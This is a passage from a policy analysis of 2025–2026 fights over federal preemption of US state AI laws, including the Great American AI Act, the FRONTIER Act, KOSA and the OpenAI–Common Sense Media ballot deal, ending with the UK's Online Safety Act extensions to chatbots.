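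Opponents answered that the line between development and use disappears in practice. In *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a letter of June 18, more than 130 organizations gave the example of a state rule that a company's chatbot may not help a user build a bioweapon. They argued that the company could comply only by training the model to refuse, because filters added afterwards are a weak last defense. Because training is development, the company could then argue that federal law blocks the rule, and the same reasoning would apply to a rule against chatbots that encourage suicide.

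They had some evidence that companies' defenders would use this argument. Critics of AB 1064, California's vetoed bill on AI companions, had complained that it would force developers to "modify how their underlying models are trained and evaluated", although the bill regulated what companies could offer to children.

ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) extended the argument to other groups. A hospital or app company that uses someone else's model can't see the training data or change the model's internal settings. ARI argued that only the developer can correct a hiring tool that discriminates, and that only the developer has the records that would prove it. A state could still ban employers from using AI in hiring, but ARI considered this a blunt measure and unlikely to happen.

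The legal question depends on the words "specifically regulating", which no existing preemption law uses. Bullock compared them with two established phrases. A federal law that preempts state laws "relating to" a subject covers a wide range of them, since a mere connection to the subject may be enough, while one that preempts laws that "expressly regulate" a subject covers only those that name it. He expected courts to interpret the draft as falling somewhere between the two and to consider what a state law does in practice.

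His main precedent was *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Under federal law, only the federal government may regulate slaughterhouses, so California instead banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the ban because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Otherwise, any state could regulate slaughterhouses by describing its rules as limits on sales. A court might similarly decide that a limit on which chatbots a company may offer to children is really a command about training.

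The draft's definition of development makes this more likely because it includes evaluating a model before deployment and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. Bullock thought the bill would almost certainly preempt a Texas law against developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He was unsure whether it would also preempt the many state chatbot laws that address "operators" but may require changes in training.

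The opponents are probably right that a company could challenge almost any AI law in court, since filing a lawsuit is easy, but the claim that it would win is much weaker. Results might vary even within a single statute, such as California's Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed three months after the draft appeared. Its time limits, parental controls and referrals to a crisis line operate after release and would probably survive. Its duty to assess risks before offering a new chatbot looks more vulnerable, at least if the company offering the chatbot also developed the model. Laws that punish people for publishing a digital replica mostly regulate use, so the signatories' warning about artists' protections seems overstated.

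But the June letter's signatories feared that a very rich company could escape a good case without winning it, because a state attorney general with a small budget would drop the case rather than spend years arguing about the word "development". The sponsors' list of preserved laws would be of limited help, because judges interpret a statute's text and don't have to follow a sponsor's explanation of it.

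### Who signed?

Complete lists of signatories exist for three of the letters.

| Organization | June 2025, against the moratorium | May 2026, to Trahan | June 2026, against the Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Federation of Teachers | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| ParentsTogether Action | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Society of Composers & Lyricists | Signed | Signed | Signed |
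| Common Sense Media | Signed | Not listed | Signed |
| Encode | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| Future of Life Institute | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| ARI | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Not listed | Not listed | Signed |
| CAIS Action Fund | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

Teachers, parents and composers signed all three, but no catastrophic-risk group did. The Alliance for Secure AI, which focuses on the dangers of advanced AI, was the only well-known frontier-safety organization to sign the June 2026 letter. The Secure AI Project and MIRI signed none of the three.

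A group whose name is missing had not necessarily changed sides. ARI advertised against preemption in Massachusetts before the draft came out, and its president, Brad Carson, called the proposal a "generational mistake". The Future of Life Institute had signed the letter to Trahan only four weeks earlier. When the White House published its own recommendations for preemption in March, the Future of Life Institute (2026) attacked them as a handout to big technology companies "at the expense of our kids, our communities, and our jobs". The institute worries mainly about superintelligence, but here too it argued in terms of present harms.

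The wording of the June letter may have put off some groups. Its signatories credited the draft with "some worthwhile provisions" but dismissed everything except preemption as "wrapping", which would be awkward to endorse for an organization that has spent years asking for independent audits. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, signed the letter but publicly praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He told the Washington Examiner, in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), that going without independent auditors was riskier than relying on them. He opposed the draft because states had already done far more about child safety and consumer protection.

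Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, by contrast, told the same newspaper that the bill gave away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return". The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no". Their opposition was reasonable from their position, since most of the bill's new safety duties concerned catastrophic risk, while many of the state laws it could override covered children, workers and consumers.

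Frontier-safety groups therefore had more reason than any of their allies to accept this proposal, but those that spoke publicly still opposed it. This is the best evidence that the alliance is more than one of convenience, though it is limited. ARI and Bullock also had their own reason to oppose the proposal, since they wanted states to remain free to pass stronger frontier laws.

Bullock thought the alliance might end if the draft clearly preempted only state frontier laws and replaced them with equivalent federal duties. In that case, he expected an overwhelming majority of AI safety advocates to support it or stay neutral, and he expected the same of child-safety advocates. He also thought it made no political sense to threaten laws with powerful supporters, such as child-safety laws, in exchange for a bill that contained no protections for children.

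### The sponsors narrow the bill

Obernolte and Trahan seem to have reached the same conclusion, and on July 23 they introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. Scott Peters, a cosponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving it, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

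The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes a much narrower form of preemption. States could not impose new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The bill expressly preserves laws that protect minors, rules on how people use AI, and generally applicable laws. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that the June draft's frontier provisions lacked. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a fresh finding.

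These changes gave child-safety groups most of what they had asked for but left state frontier laws open to preemption. One would therefore expect the coalition to divide, with parents' groups losing interest and frontier advocates deciding whether federal powers were worth the loss of state laws.

ARI welcomed the improvements but still had objections. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that preemption would begin at once, while a market of licensed auditors would take years to develop. The three-year limit was gone, so states would lose these powers permanently. Developers would also be the first to decide whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it. Although the sponsors had tried to exempt laws protecting patients and consumers, ARI still worried that courts might apply the preemption clause to them, so it kept present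 harms in its argument.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats will control the House from January 2027, which improves the chances of that version. Deciding whether a state law is more protective than the federal one could still be difficult, for example if a state required more frequent audits but gave the auditors less access.

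### Blocking a bill and passing one

A composer may want to keep the ELVIS Act, a nurse may want to keep a law on automated decisions, and an advocate of frontier AI regulation may want to keep SB 53. If one federal bill threatens all three laws, they can sign the same letter against it without knowing the details of each other's laws, ranking the dangers of AI, or saying which federal rules they would accept.

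Legislative procedure also helps opponents of preemption, who can stop a bill at any of several stages. A bill must normally get through committees and both chambers, overcome a possible Senate filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end, and avoid a veto. Obernolte and Trahan acknowledged the difficulty when they wrote that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Jung likewise argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise.

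The coalition's own influence is hard to measure because the draft also met resistance from others and might have stalled without the parents' groups and unions. The Office of State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) reports that state legislators from 42 states opposed the Great American AI Act. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican in the House, called federal preemption a "non-starter". The technology industry group NetChoice disliked the audits, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements for companies.

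These defeats also don't show that present-harm groups would make sacrifices to protect frontier laws. They rejected the 2025 exemption for children's laws because they thought it would fail in court, and they rejected the Great American AI Act partly for the same reason. It would be much stronger evidence of solidarity if a parents' group turned down an exemption it trusted in order to save SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, which explicitly protects laws on minors, comes closest to offering such an exemption, but the House has not brought the bill to a vote, so no group has had to choose.

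To get a frontier law passed, the same organizations would have to settle questions they have been able to leave open. Steinhauser wants licensed private auditors. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, which signed the same June letter, says that without federal staff to enforce them, the draft's rules are "just words on paper". Both could oppose the draft without resolving that difference, but a bill would have to specify who inspects the models and who pays for the inspections.

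## Can protections for children or artists be traded for weaker frontier oversight?

Two negotiations in 2026 tested whether companies and governments could deal with present-harm groups separately. In California, OpenAI and the children's nonprofit Common Sense Media merged their rival ballot measures on chatbots. In Washington, Senator Marsha Blackburn and the White House discussed passing laws protecting children and artists in exchange for overriding some state AI laws. The California deal did not involve frontier rules, and the federal talks had produced no law overriding state AI rules by the end of November.

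### Two rival ballot measures

Californians can put a proposed law directly to voters if they collect enough signatures. Common Sense Media proposed such a measure in fall 2025, after Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, its bill on AI companions for minors. According to CalMatters, the measure would have barred minors from using chatbots capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk and banned students' smartphones in schools.

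In December, OpenAI proposed its own measure, which largely repeated a chatbot law that Newsom had just signed. Critics called the measure a manipulative attempt to block stronger protections. Under both proposals, the measure with more "yes" votes would prevail, so a mild law could defeat a strict one even if most voters supported both.

A nonprofit would also struggle to match what a rich company can spend on a ballot campaign. In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million on Proposition 22, a successful measure that exempted them from giving drivers full employment benefits. OpenAI's support removed the danger of such an expensive fight, but it also tied the campaign to a company the measure would regulate.

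On January 9, 2026, the two organizations announced a merged measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) listed its main terms:

- Companies would have to distinguish children from adults and apply protective settings to users under 18.
- Chatbots could not simulate romance with children, make them emotionally dependent or lead them to think they were talking to a human.
- Parents would get controls over their children's use, and alerts if a child showed signs of self-harm.
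- Companies could not aim advertising at children, or sell minors' data without a parent's consent.
- Companies would assess risks to children every year and undergo independent audits, with the results going to the state attorney general, who could investigate and seek penalties.

OpenAI accepted audits and other duties well beyond its original proposal. Common Sense Media gave up the smartphone ban and, more importantly, the ban on minors' use of chatbots capable of sexual talk. Newsom had objected to a similar capability-based ban in AB 1064.

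OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 only months before the company partnered with Common Sense Media. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, attributed the partnership's appeal to Common Sense Media's credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. He thought such trust was essential to OpenAI's "societal license" to operate. OpenAI faced several lawsuits over suicides and delusions at the time. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, cited polls showing overwhelming support for stronger protections among voters of all parties.

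The announced terms did not address catastrophic risk. They did not require Common Sense Media to oppose separate California measures, proposed by other people, that would have given a state commission the power to slow, stop or shut down AI models. The direct concession was a weaker rule for children, though the merger may also have helped OpenAI appear to welcome regulation, which could be useful in a dispute over frontier rules.

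### Why other child-safety groups objected

The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, which had sponsored laws on deepfakes and AI, sent legislators a letter opposing the OpenAI-backed ballot measure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes their complaints.

John Bennett, who directs CITED, objected first to how the deal came about. Child and consumer advocates had been lobbying together for strong laws, and Common Sense Media then negotiated with OpenAI on its own. He also found the tactics puzzling, because advocates usually begin with an extremely strong measure and use it to bargain with legislators, but this measure began as a compromise.

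The groups also argued that the measure's definition of "severe harms" left out emotional distress from companion chatbots and psychological harm from age-inappropriate content. The definition might therefore protect companies from claims that families could otherwise bring under existing California law.

Their third concern was that if voters approved the measure, the legislature could change it only by a two-thirds vote. Bennett feared that legislators could not respond quickly to new dangers. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the chatbot law that OpenAI's first proposal resembled, praised the merger as a breakthrough but objected on similar grounds to putting the rules into the state constitution. The sponsors may have accepted part of that criticism. The signature requirement in press reports fell from 874,641, the number California requires for a constitutional amendment, to 546,651,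 the number for an ordinary statute. An ordinary statute passed by voters would still have been hard to amend.

Common Sense Media did not answer these points directly. It replied that no state would have stronger protections for young people who use AI, whether voters or the legislature passed the measure. Steyer had said from the start that he would use whatever political tool got most of what he wanted for children.

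The sponsors later shelved the measure, and legislators drew on it when they wrote SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September. Moving to the legislature probably suited both sponsors, since it spared them a statewide campaign. It also gave Padilla and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan the public process they had asked for, and it met some of the critics' objections. SB 1119 lets harmed children and their parents sue over some violations, a right that was not in the measure's announced terms, and a simple majority of legislators can amend it.

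The merged measure therefore became a bargaining position in the legislature, much as Bennett thought a ballot measure should, though a weaker one than he wanted. The measure may also have brought protections sooner, because OpenAI had already publicly accepted outside audits. But Newsom had promised a new bill when he vetoed AB 1064, so something like SB 1119 might have passed anyway.

### The exemption in the 2025 executive order

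The federal bargain began with an exemption for children. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so President Trump's December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed White House advisers to recommend a national framework that Congress could pass to override those laws.

That recommendation was supposed to leave alone state laws on children's online safety and "other topics as shall be determined", according to Duball in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*. State frontier laws had no explicit exemption. Exempting child-safety laws made political sense because child-safety groups had helped defeat the moratorium a few months earlier and might have stayed out of the next fight if they believed their own laws were safe.

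In its March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the White House said states should keep their traditional powers to protect children and consumers and to prevent fraud. Even so, the conservative Daily Signal described the recommendations as a ceiling on child-safety protections and contrasted them with Blackburn's proposal, which set a floor.

### Blackburn's draft

Blackburn had already made one such bargain, over the 2025 moratorium. She abandoned it after loud criticism, especially from children's online safety advocates, according to Time (2025). On March 18, 2026, two days before the White House published its framework, she released a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

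Duball's account describes a very broad bill. It would have:

- placed a duty of care on AI developers toward children under 17;
- let people sue over harm to children from defectively designed AI systems;
- added the protections for voices and likenesses in the NO FAKES Act and the age checks for chatbots in the GUARD Act;
- phased out Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post;
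- required outside audits for political bias.

The draft's preemption was fairly narrow. Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, thought it would preserve generally applicable state AI laws, such as those on bias audits and automated decisions. States could also go further than the federal rules on children's safety.

The draft also offered something to frontier advocates, though perhaps clumsily. Leong warned that it might let officials demand the code, training data and weights of advanced AI systems. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.) She called this an extraordinary demand that no other American industry faces.

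Calli Schroder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought the draft failed because it tried to please both the president and people worried about AI's demonstrable harms. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* judged the draft unlikely to advance as written. Blackburn had not formally introduced it at that point.

### The June trade

By June, Blackburn was negotiating a smaller package with the White House. It included the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the NO FAKES Act and age verification, according to Axios' *Scoop*. In return for its support, the White House would get federal preemption of some state AI laws. None of the elements Blackburn's office listed concerned catastrophic risk.

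The effect on frontier oversight depended on which state AI laws the federal law would preempt. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* explains that Blackburn's office described the preemption as based on subject matter, meaning that the federal law would displace state AI laws only on topics it covered. On that reading, a law about children, replicas and age checks would not affect SB 53, and frontier advocates would lose nothing. A broader clause could have removed state frontier laws without replacing them.

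The narrow version would have given the AI industry much less, so the White House had less reason to make the deal. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* reports that the administration's factions disagreed about how broad preemption should be. A package narrow enough for child-safety groups might have offered little to those who wanted to override state AI laws.

Protections for children were a natural concession because preemption had little chance in Congress without them. Performers brought less voting power, but the NO FAKES Act was easy for most AI developers to accept because it barely restricts general-purpose models. Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, could present the package as a victory for children and the state's musicians.

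### KOSA and the House's KIDS Act

Child-safety groups had wanted KOSA for years. Blackburn and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal first introduced it in 2022. The Senate passed a version by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never took it up. The Senate's 2026 version would require online platforms to turn on their strongest privacy settings for minors by default, give parents new controls and undergo independent audits.

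Its central provision is a duty of care. Platforms would have to "exercise reasonable care" in designing features to prevent and reduce harm to children and teenagers, according to K-12 Dive. The harms include eating disorders, depression and anxiety. If a company knew that endless scrolling was making some of its teenage users depressed, for example, it would have to take reasonable steps to reduce that harm, and might have to change the design.

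The House passed a weaker bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 to 117 on June 29, 2026. It would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" on certain harms, such as threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The company in the example could probably comply without removing endless scrolling, though it might have to offer parents a way to limit it. The bill would also require chatbots to have parental controls and to disclose that they are not human.

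| | Senate's KOSA | House's KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | Reasonable care in the design of features | Reasonable policies on listed harms |
| Harms emphasized | Include depression, anxiety and eating disorders | Include violent threats, sexual exploitation and drug sales |
| Stricter state laws on children | Allowed | Allowed, according to its sponsors; some senators doubted it |
| Duties on frontier developers to prevent catastrophe | None | None |

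House leaders opposed KOSA's duty of care partly because it would expose companies to many negligence lawsuits. Civil liberties groups fear that platforms would remove lawful material, such as pages about being gay or about healthy eating, to avoid blame for harm. John Perrino of the Internet Society, who took no position on the bill, pointed out in The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* that one administration might define reasonable conduct differently from the next. Frontier bills that use a duty of care would have the same problem, although evidence that a model can help make a weapon is easier to define than evidence that an app causes anxiety.

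Child-safety groups won an important change to the KIDS Act. An earlier version could have blocked stricter state laws, and 45 state attorneys general warned against it in May. Energy and Commerce Committee leaders then agreed to let states pass stricter laws. The Record credits parents who had lost children with a pivotal role in the talks. Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, considered the dispute over preemption settled.

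Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the House bill's wording would have prevented landmark social media lawsuits in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the House compromise, replied that its explicit purpose was to let states pass and enforce stronger laws.

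The final House bill also left out preemption of state AI laws, according to Politico's *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026). The House therefore passed a children's bill without the trade Blackburn was negotiating, though the bill lacked the duty of care that she and most child-safety groups wanted.

### Meta changes its position

Meta reportedly dropped its opposition to Blackburn's package because it wanted the preemption clause and supported another bill in the package, the App Store Accountability Act. That bill might shift some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google (Mitchell, 2026, *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*).

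An advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that Meta's support "makes me very concerned that it's a KOSA that I wouldn't want". That suspicion is reasonable but not conclusive, since a company can support a good law to burden its competitors or to avoid something worse. OpenAI's support for the California measure was similarly ambiguous, and the eventual law imposed duties that technology companies had resisted.

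Child-safety groups were worried mainly about preemption. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, said the preemption clause should reach no further than the protections in the federal bill. He said his group would oppose the whole package if the White House insisted on broader preemption.

In June, White House staff briefed four advocacy groups, including the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, on five points. According to people familiar with the meeting, two of the points concerned preemption that went well beyond state laws that conflicted with the package. The affected laws would include state social media protections, such as age verification and parental consent, and state versions of the GUARD Act. A White House official said the meeting was preliminary and the administration had no position on the proposals.

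If the account is accurate, state laws on children's safety were up for negotiation only six months after the executive order's promise to leave them alone. That gives any group good reason to distrust an exemption that exists only in a policy statement. One mother who had lost a child to suicide told Mitchell it was "devastating" that the White House had left bereaved parents out of its discussions.

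Some opponents of regulation disliked the trade too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wanted Congress to pass preemption on its own and warned that combining the issues could sabotage all of them. The free-market James Madison Institute called preemption on these terms "a Pyrrhic victory" because Americans would give up their freedom to speak online in exchange.

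### The package stalls

On July 20, Blackburn and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, met Trump in the Oval Office but left without his final endorsement. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) cites reports that Cruz doubted the package's chances in the Senate, although he later seemed ready to back it.

Blumenthal, KOSA's other main sponsor, wanted no preemption in the children's bill. Cantwell saw no need "to tie it to bad AI policy". The trade therefore risked losing Democrats who had supported KOSA for years.

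On August 5, the Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote as a separate bill. It also advanced a bill on AI toys, a bill on children's privacy when they use chatbots, and the CHATBOT Act, which would require parents' consent before minors open chatbot accounts (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). KOSA's supporters still expected difficulty in the full Senate and the House. Some thought its best remaining chance was the session between the November elections and the end of this Congress in January.

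Child safety crowded out AI bills on the committee's schedule, though apparently not for long. The committee was expected to take up AI bills at a meeting before the August recess, but Cruz canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By mid-September, he was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

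That bill would let the government block the release of some unsafe models, override state AI laws, and create a duty of care for preventing catastrophic harm. Under one version, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators had not yet published a text. Even so, the proposed trade for overriding state AI laws had changed from protections for children and artists in June to federal oversight of frontier models in September.

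### An example with invented numbers

A simple example shows when a child-safety group would gain from a separate deal. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose a child-safety group values a children's law at 10 points and a frontier law at 2. A catastrophic-risk group values the frontier law at 10 and the children's law at 2. If they campaign together for a package of both laws, it has a 50% chance of passing. Otherwise neither law passes.

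The child-safety group has a 50% chance of success, and success is worth 12 points to it (10 + 2), so its expected gain is 6 points. The catastrophic-risk group's expected gain is also 6 points.

A company then offers to stop fighting the children's law if the child-safety group accepts a bill that rules out the frontier law. Under this deal, the children's law has an 80% chance of passing, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points to the child-safety group, 2 more than it would have without the deal. The catastrophic-risk group loses 4.4 points, dropping to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6.

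| | Joint campaign | Broad separate deal | Narrow separate deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a children's law | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a frontier law | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Expected value to the child-safety group | 6 | 8 | 8.6 |
| Expected value to the catastrophic-risk group | 6 | 1.6 | 4.6 |

In this example, the child-safety group cares about catastrophe but accepts the broad deal because the joint campaign is too likely to fail. It would refuse the deal if the joint package had a better than two-thirds chance of passing, since two-thirds of 12 points is 8.

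Suppose both groups had publicly promised to reject any separate deal, and the child-safety group would lose 3 points in trust and donations if it broke that promise. The broad deal is now worth 8 − 3 = 5 points to the group, less than the 6 points from the joint campaign, so it refuses. Any penalty above 2 points would lead it to refuse.

But the promise could also make the company fight harder. If the joint campaign's chance of success fell to 40%, the campaign would be worth only 4.8 points to the child-safety group, which would do better by breaking the promise.

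Suppose there is no public promise, but the child-safety group might need the catastrophic-risk group's help with another bill next year. That help would be worth 4 points, and the catastrophic-risk group would refuse to help a group that had abandoned it. Accepting the deal gains the child-safety group 2 points now but loses it 4 points later if it needs the help. It should reject the deal if it thinks the chance of needing the help is above 50%.

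This works only if the help is real, because a child-safety group that has never received useful support from frontier advocates has little to lose. Encode, which supported the chatbot bill SB 1119 from its first hearings, could plausibly withdraw something of value.

The catastrophic-risk group could also offer help immediately. It would lose 4.4 points from the broad deal, while the child-safety group would gain only 2. If their points are comparable, both groups could do better than they would under that deal. For example, the catastrophic-risk group could lend lobbyists to the campaign for the children's law, as long as the help was worth more than 2 points to the child-safety group and the catastrophic-risk group gave up less than 4.4 points by providing it.

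The last column of the table shows a narrow deal that leaves the frontier law a 30% chance. The child-safety group prefers this deal to the broad one because the group places some value on the frontier law. So it has a reason to ask for narrow preemption even if it has made no promises to anyone.

### A real commitment

On September 16, 2026, Common Sense Media joined the main frontier-safety groups in a letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published. The other signatories included the CAIS Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Secure AI Project and Cochrane's Institute for Family Studies. The signatories asked for binding safety standards for advanced AI set by the government rather than companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed.

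The signatories called these safeguards "the minimum threshold" for a federal framework. They said that other measures, including more protection for children who use chatbots, also deserved attention, but did not include them in the minimum. This was a considerable step for Common Sense Media, which had negotiated alone with OpenAI eight months earlier and was now publicly setting conditions, mostly about frontier models, for a federal AI law.

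The letter makes a separate deal harder to defend but does not rule one out. The signatories did not promise to oppose every bill that fell short, and Common Sense Media could still support a children's law that left state frontier laws alone. But the signatories wrote that Congress should not remove strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal ones. If Common Sense Media later accepted KOSA together with preemption of SB 53, opponents could quote that sentence against it.

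### Do separate deals betray allies?

Defenders of such deals can point out that Congress had been considering KOSA for more than four years, and that children were using chatbots throughout. Representative Bill Foster, who voted for the KIDS Act despite his doubts, told Politico that members have to "vote for things that are imperfect all the time". A children's organization also raises money by promising to protect children, so its supporters might reasonably feel misled if it gave up a good law for the sake of a frontier bill.

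The charge of betrayal also assumes that Common Sense Media owed its allies something. In January 2026, other children's advocates had the strongest grounds for complaint, because they had worked alongside the group and it had weakened their bargaining position. Advocates of frontier oversight had not lost any law, and no public agreement required the group to consult them.

The federal package could have done more damage. If Congress had adopted broad preemption, a group that endorsed the package would have helped override laws that other people had won, on subjects where the package offered them nothing in return. The loss would also have been hard to reverse, because states could not have passed new frontier laws until Congress changed the law. "Betrayal" seems a fair word for knowingly accepting that, especially after the September letter, but not for accepting the narrow version that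 Blackburn described.

Evidence is mixed on whether separate deals bring protections sooner. OpenAI's agreement with Common Sense Media may have sped up SB 1119. The federal trade produced little for children. KOSA's Democratic supporters objected to it, and the bill advanced in August only as a standalone measure. KOSA had also failed in earlier years without preemption, so the trade did not cause all of the bill's difficulties, but it doesn't seem to have solved any of them.

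Cochrane's rule, that preemption should go no further than the protections in the same bill, would prevent most of the damage to frontier oversight. Under it, Congress could pass KOSA and the NO FAKES Act without disturbing SB 53. Child-safety groups and performers would only have to refuse to trade away state laws on subjects their own bill does not cover. They could do this without ranking the dangers of AI or giving up a law they wanted.

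## What do Britain and the European Union show?

Britain has no state AI laws for a national act to override, and the government controls most of Parliament's timetable. Ministers can therefore largely decide which AI laws come first. Since 2023 they have extended a law that began with children's safety and repeatedly put off a law on testing frontier models. One of those delays was linked to a dispute over copyright. The European Union put copyright and catastrophic risk into a single code of practice, so neither had to wait for a separate law.

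### From Molly Russell to the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell died in London in November 2017, aged 14, after viewing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide on social media. Her father, Ian, began speaking publicly about her death in early 2019. That April, the government proposed a duty of care for online platforms. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He said the material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

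Walker's finding gave the family an official decision about causation, although a coroner can't hold a company liable. Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI produced no such decision because the parties settled. As Birkland would expect, the finding did not create the law, since the Online Safety Bill was already before Parliament, but it probably made the bill harder to drop.

The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. Search engines and services that host users' posts must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures against it. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal material, including content that encourages suicide. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

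### Grok exposes a gap

Legislators designed the Act around posts and search results. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that doesn't let users interact with each other, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. A companion app where a teenager chats only with the bot could meet all three conditions.

In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualized fake images of women and children. Ofcom continued an investigation into the social network X but decided not to investigate xAI over the separate Grok app, according to CREATe, a research center at the University of Glasgow. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content, DW reported.

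In March the House of Lords voted to go further, approving amendments that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, and got the power to do so in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act became law at about the same time.

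The table lists the main additions, as described in Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) and Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*.

| Addition in 2026 | What it does | Does it govern how developers train or test frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown duty | Companies must remove an intimate image shared without consent within 48 hours of being notified, and stop people from uploading it again | No |
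| New offenses | Individuals and companies can commit a crime through AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Only for tools of that kind |
| Power over chatbots | Ministers can bring more chatbots under the rules on illegal content through secondary legislation, which needs no new act | Not directly |
| Power over children's access | Ministers can restrict children's use of online services, possibly including a social media ban | No |

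The chatbot power could affect frontier developers such as OpenAI and xAI because they also run chatbots. They might have to retrain a model to stop it from producing illegal content. But the power is meant to protect users from that content, and does not give officials a right to examine a model before release.

A proposal from November 2025 came closer to frontier oversight. Making a child abuse image could be a crime even in a test, so ministers wanted to let approved AI developers and child-protection organizations test whether models could produce such images. This would help people find out what a model can do before its public release. However, the proposal permitted tests without requiring them, and it covered sexual images, not weapons or loss of control.

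Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, warned that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would add complexity to an Act he already considered too prescriptive. For the same reason, drafters of a law on frontier AI might prefer to write a new Act rather than extend this one.

The Online Safety Act supports the argument that a law on a visible harm can expand, but its extensions have covered similar harms. Each concerned children, sexual images or illegal content, and followed pressure from people affected by these harms. Ministers could reasonably claim that the new powers met a general demand for AI regulation, such as the petition in Social Change Lab's British trial.

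Ministers have also not chosen Ofcom to handle frontier risks. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) mentioned deepfakes, "nudification" tools and frontier agents close together. For incidents involving agents, he turned to the National Cyber Security Centre, the AI Security Institute (AISI) and his own officials. AISI is the government body that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with the companies.

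### The short bill that ministers put off

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers planned a short bill under which AISI would vet new models. In early 2025, Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* reported that the bill would not appear before the summer.

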